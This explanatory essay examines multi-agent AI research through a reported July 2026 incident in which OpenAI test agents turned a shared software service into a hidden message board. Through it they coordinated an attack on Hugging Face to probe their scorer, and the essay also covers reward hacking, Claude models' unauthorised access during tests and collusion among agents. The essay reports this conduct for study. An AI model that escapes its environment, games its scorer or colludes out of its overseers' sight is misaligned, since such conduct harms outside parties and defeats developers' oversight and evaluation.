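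Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR's main measure is the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated, and METR did not consider the figures robust.

A hypothetical example shows the effect. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person eight hours, and it solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three.

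| How the evaluator treats cheating | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 4 out of 10 | Below eight hours |
| As success | 7 out of 10 | Above eight hours |
| As no attempt | 4 out of 7 | Above eight hours |

Counting the three attempts as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Counting them as failures may underrate it, because it might have solved some of those tasks without the shortcut. Leaving them out is fair only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it could solve and tasks it could not. The evaluator can resolve this by closing the loophole and rerunning the tasks, provided the model does not find another loophole.

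## Which early problems return in agents built on language models

Reward hacking, learned price collusion and exploitable Go programs have all persisted beyond the systems in which researchers first found them. It is less clear whether the early problems between agents also return in groups of language-model agents, because these agents start out very different from earlier ones.

### What the new agents start with

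A Q-learner usually starts with an empty table, and a belief-desire-intention agent starts with whatever a programmer wrote down. A language-model agent starts with broad knowledge taken from text. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s. A developer could permanently add a fact to an expert system and trace every conclusion the system drew from it. A language model has no list of facts to edit. A user can put a new fact in the prompt, where it lasts for one session, or a developer can retrain the model, which is expensive and changes much else in it.

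Early agents exchanged messages in formal languages, while language-model agents mostly use ordinary language, so they don't need to agree on a format in advance. But ordinary language is ambiguous and makes it harder to tell information from instructions. A Contract Net node could not mistake a bid for an order, whereas a language-model agent that reads "please take over the second task" may treat it as a command, whoever wrote it.

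TD-Gammon began by playing at random, whereas developers now apply reinforcement learning to a model that has already learned from text. Such a model seldom has to discover a useful action by chance, but its wider knowledge also gives it more ways to earn the reward, including many that the designer has not considered.

One agent may have several designers, with one company training the model, another writing its instructions and a third supplying its tools. Early researchers studied agents from rival designers, but each designer wrote its own agent's rules.

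### The Hugging Face incident

Much of the evidence about large groups of these agents comes from an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had its own task and its own closed-off environment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had used a shared service for installing software as an unsanctioned message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the 1,200 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

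Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and accepted free use of its models but no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the report.

OpenAI confirms in its technical report that the agents got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do.

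Many of the agents had been given tasks that probably had no legitimate solution. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model. These make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. In terms of the early theory, OpenAI had intended to run thousands of separate decision problems with one agent each, but the shared service joined many of them into a single game.

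### What the agents were looking for

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face more to learn how the test's automated scorer worked than to steal answers. The agents had already found a way to produce the expected answer without doing the task. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it and fail them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never added such a check.

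For 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, the investigators had a language model list every motive in the agents' written reasoning.

| Motive | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
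| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions. The two accounts are closer than they seem, because most of these agents gave both motives. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the 100 agents, and solutions or records were the main motive for about 30. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered some of the attacking agents, made this classification. The investigators did not have time to check it carefully and could not rule out that the model's analysis was misleading.

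Agents often recognised in writing that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the records found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one tried to.

### Why so few agents held back

The early theory explains the cheating fairly well, because the score rewarded a result that many agents could not reach honestly. It explains less well why the agents helped one another. Suppose an experiment on the scorer lowers one agent's chance of passing by 20 percentage points and raises the chances of 300 others by 1 point each. The group gains the equivalent of three passes and loses a fifth of one. But an agent that cares only about its own score should let another agent run the experiment and read the results on the board.

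Wijk and colleagues saw little of this free-riding. Agents volunteered for experiments that would almost certainly make them fail, and others recruited and pressed them to do so. Some volunteers had little to lose. Many expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway, and recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their computing budget. The agent that first proposed one type of experiment later weighed its own odds in a more ambitious version, put the benefit at under 5 per cent and the risk at perhaps over 20 per cent, and withdrew.

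Agents freely shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, and how little effort sharing took does not explain why. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and believes they generalised this habit to improvised channels. Game theory predicts players' behaviour from their payoffs, so it cannot explain how training gave separately scored agents a tendency to help one another.

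*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report for the Cooperative AI Foundation by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, had already sorted failures among advanced agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals harm one another. In collusion, agents cooperate when people do not want them to, as they did in July 2026. The report also names seven factors that make such failures more likely, including unequal information, network effects and difficulty making trustworthy commitments. It illustrates the risks with examples but doesn't estimate how common they are.

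### Pauses in reinforcement learning

OpenAI traced the problem to training, where its models had sometimes received a reward after breaking out of their intended limits, which reinforced the behavior. One agent had to recreate a software library that it was not allowed to see. It gained access to the original, copied it and earned the reward.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

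Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. A misconfigured outside test environment had left the models connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, along with outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the start of September.

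A pause gives developers time to fix training environments, but it doesn't change what a model has already learned. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of such serious misbehaviour. It has since added a test with no permitted solution, and it is repairing or removing environments that reward bad behaviour. OpenAI reports that the instructions and software it uses in public products can cut the tendency to break into outside systems more than a hundredfold on the same test, though it describes some of these experiments as preliminary.

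### Non-stationarity

A language-model agent normally keeps the same parameters while it works, so two such agents playing rock, paper, scissors do not keep relearning their strategies in response to each other, as two Q-learners do. Non-stationarity is more likely to return during training, when many copies of a model learn at once and can affect one another.

The research model behind most of the July attack had trained while agents were leaving notes for one another on the same shared service. Looking for notes is worthwhile only if others write them, so the best policy for one agent depended on what the others had learned. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, while more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. The agents may have been making the channel more useful to one another, but the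 review did not test that explanation, and the habit of collaborating could have produced the same rise.

Agents can also change within a run, because what they read affects what they do next. On 11 July, the share of the board's active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent within hours of a single discovery. A prediction based on the agents' behaviour that morning would have been wrong by the afternoon, although no parameter had changed. A falling learning rate, the usual condition for Q-learning to converge, does not address this kind of change.

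### Choosing among conventions

The message board also led to a common-interest game much like the one with two drivers on a road without rules. As the board filled, messages became hard to find. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently. A few minutes after that, it wanted to answer a peer, found that the peer had no mailbox, and went back to the main board.

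The peer began using the new mailbox about five hours later, and other agents then copied the arrangement. Wijk and colleagues counted about 19,500 messages that used mailboxes by 13 July. The agents had twice drawn the idea from their general knowledge, but it was useless until enough of them adopted it.

Agents find it harder to settle on one outcome when they prefer different ones. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Elif Akata and colleagues had models play many rounds of simple two-player games. GPT-4 did well in games like the prisoner's dilemma but poorly in the battle of the sexes, in which both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which. When its partner alternated between the two options, GPT-4 failed to alternate with it. It did better when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own. This shows that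 a model can predict a pattern and still fail to act on the prediction, though GPT-4 is now an old model, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

### Failures and credit in teams

Teams of language-model agents also fail at ordinary work. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues identified 14 kinds of failure by having experts read 150 records of such teams working on tasks such as programming and mathematics. Annotators who applied the list separately agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A language model then used the list to label more than 1,600 records from seven systems.

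Roughly two fifths of the failures came from system design, such as agents that repeated steps or failed to recognize when to stop. About a third came from interactions between agents. In one case, an agent had the required username format but did not share it with the agent that was trying to log in, which never asked for it. Most of the rest involved poor checking of the result. These shares are specific to the systems and tasks chosen, and the models in those systems are no longer current.

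When several agents work together, it is hard to tell which one caused a failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Shaokun Zhang and colleagues tested methods for doing this on failure records from 127 systems. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right about 54 per cent of the time, and the best for finding the decisive step about 14 per cent. This is the old problem of assigning credit between agents, although the task here is to diagnose a failure rather than to learn from a shared reward.

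Difference rewards still offer a remedy in principle, since a developer can remove an agent and run the team again. If a team solves 60 per cent of its tasks with a reviewing agent and 58 per cent without it, the reviewer contributes 2 percentage points. But results vary from run to run, and measuring that difference with a standard error of 1 percentage point would take about 4,800 runs of each version.

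A related confusion affects claims about whole systems. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, points out that a gain credited to using several agents may come from a better starting prompt, from memory kept between runs or from a scorer that is easy to game. He proposes describing each of these parts separately and changing one at a time.

### Rules without a designer

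In early systems, designers wrote coordination rules, such as the Contract Net and social laws, before the agents met. The agents on the July message board had no such rules because OpenAI had not intended them to meet, so they made up their own. An agent could be the "owner" of a shared file, call a "hold" on changes to it or veto another agent's plan. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work from that coordinator, either directly or through other agents.

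These rules sometimes worked well. When the owner of a shared file stopped responding, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then restored the missing file from its own copy. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent asked permission to email a real researcher from a compromised account. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent complied.

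At other times the rules failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when nobody answered. Another found that somebody had changed shared files that it had put on hold. Anyone could post under any name, and one agent accidentally posted as another, which set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys, and by 13 July they had sent 429 signed messages. But at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

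Gilad Zlotkin and Jeffrey Rosenschein warned that a social law may not be stable if an agent can gain by breaking it. The warning applies to the agents on the board, which had no way to punish a broken hold. But Zlotkin and Rosenschein assumed that the rule-breaker is selfish, and much of the trouble in July came from haste, mistaken identity and silence among agents that were trying to help one another.

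### Old languages and new protocols

Developers who want agents to communicate now have many protocols to choose from. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) classifies nine that are open source and in active use, and treats KQML and FIPA's language as forerunners.

| | KQML and FIPA | The nine current protocols |
|---|---|---|
| Form of a message | Formal, labelled with an act such as asking or informing | Between agents, a mixture of free text and structured data |
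| Agreement on meaning | Agents need shared definitions beforehand | Most offer several set formats, and two let agents negotiate one during the exchange |
| Finding other agents | Often through middle agents | Rarely without some central directory |
| Partners | Other agents | Other agents, or tools and sources of data |
| Open problem | Nobody can check that a sender is sincere | Privacy and the enforcement of policies |

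No standard is generally accepted yet. Sander and colleagues expect some convergence in the short term, but they doubt that one protocol can be versatile, efficient and easy to adopt all at once, and they think a set of layered protocols is more likely than a single standard. Ordinary language can express almost anything, and any language-model agent can read it, but the agent has to run a large model to interpret each message. A fixed format takes little computation to process, but every developer must first build support for it. Developers are also choosing among equilibria, since each gains from a common standard but may prefer its own.

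### Reinvention or a new subject?

Some researchers think that much of this work repeats what the older field already did. In *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, Botti (2025) argues that "agentic" and "multiagentic" are mostly new labels for agents and multiagent systems. He wants developers to adopt the older field's standards, communication languages and methods for coordination, negotiation and trust. Bădică and colleagues largely agree. They also report a claim by prominent multiagent researchers that many language-model "multi-agent systems" lack real autonomy and social interaction. That may be true of a fixed chain of prompts, but it is hard to defend for the agents on OpenAI's message board.

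The case for the old vocabulary is strong, because "common-interest game" and "credit assignment" describe current failures well. But that vocabulary was never entirely settled. Botti cites the definition of an agent as situated, autonomous and flexible, then gives a thermostat as an example, although Jennings and colleagues had expressly ruled thermostats out. New terms also keep appearing. Akhbari proposes a vocabulary because, he says, developers of automated research systems lack a common one. It covers who the agents are, what each may do, how they communicate, what they share and who acts next, all of which a multiagent researcher of the 1990s would recognise. He also counts the scorer as part of the system, because the agents optimise its score directly and may learn to game it.

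The vocabulary of this early research is easier to apply to language-model agents than its theorems are. Q-learning's guarantee requires a separate table entry for every action in every state, which is impossible when the state is a long text. The proofs about honest bargaining assume that agents calculate costs exactly and look after only their own interests. The July incident casts doubt on the assumption of self-interest, at least for copies of one model.

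In the earlier telephone auction, the lowest bidder received the second-lowest bid, which was the second carrier's honest 20 cents a minute. The second carrier loses either way, so it gives up nothing by bidding 25, which raises the winner's payment from 20 to 23 cents, the third carrier's bid. A selfish agent has no reason to do this favour, but an agent with a habit of helping its peers might. The agents in the July incident all worked for one company, so it doesn't show that rival firms' agents would behave like this, but it does give designers reason to test for such favours before relying on the old proof.

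Better protocols would not have prevented the incident either. KQML, FIPA and most of their successors help agents understand one another, and the agents on the message board did so without a standard. They lacked enforced limits on whom they could contact and what they could do together. Sander and colleagues list policy enforcement among the gaps in current protocols.
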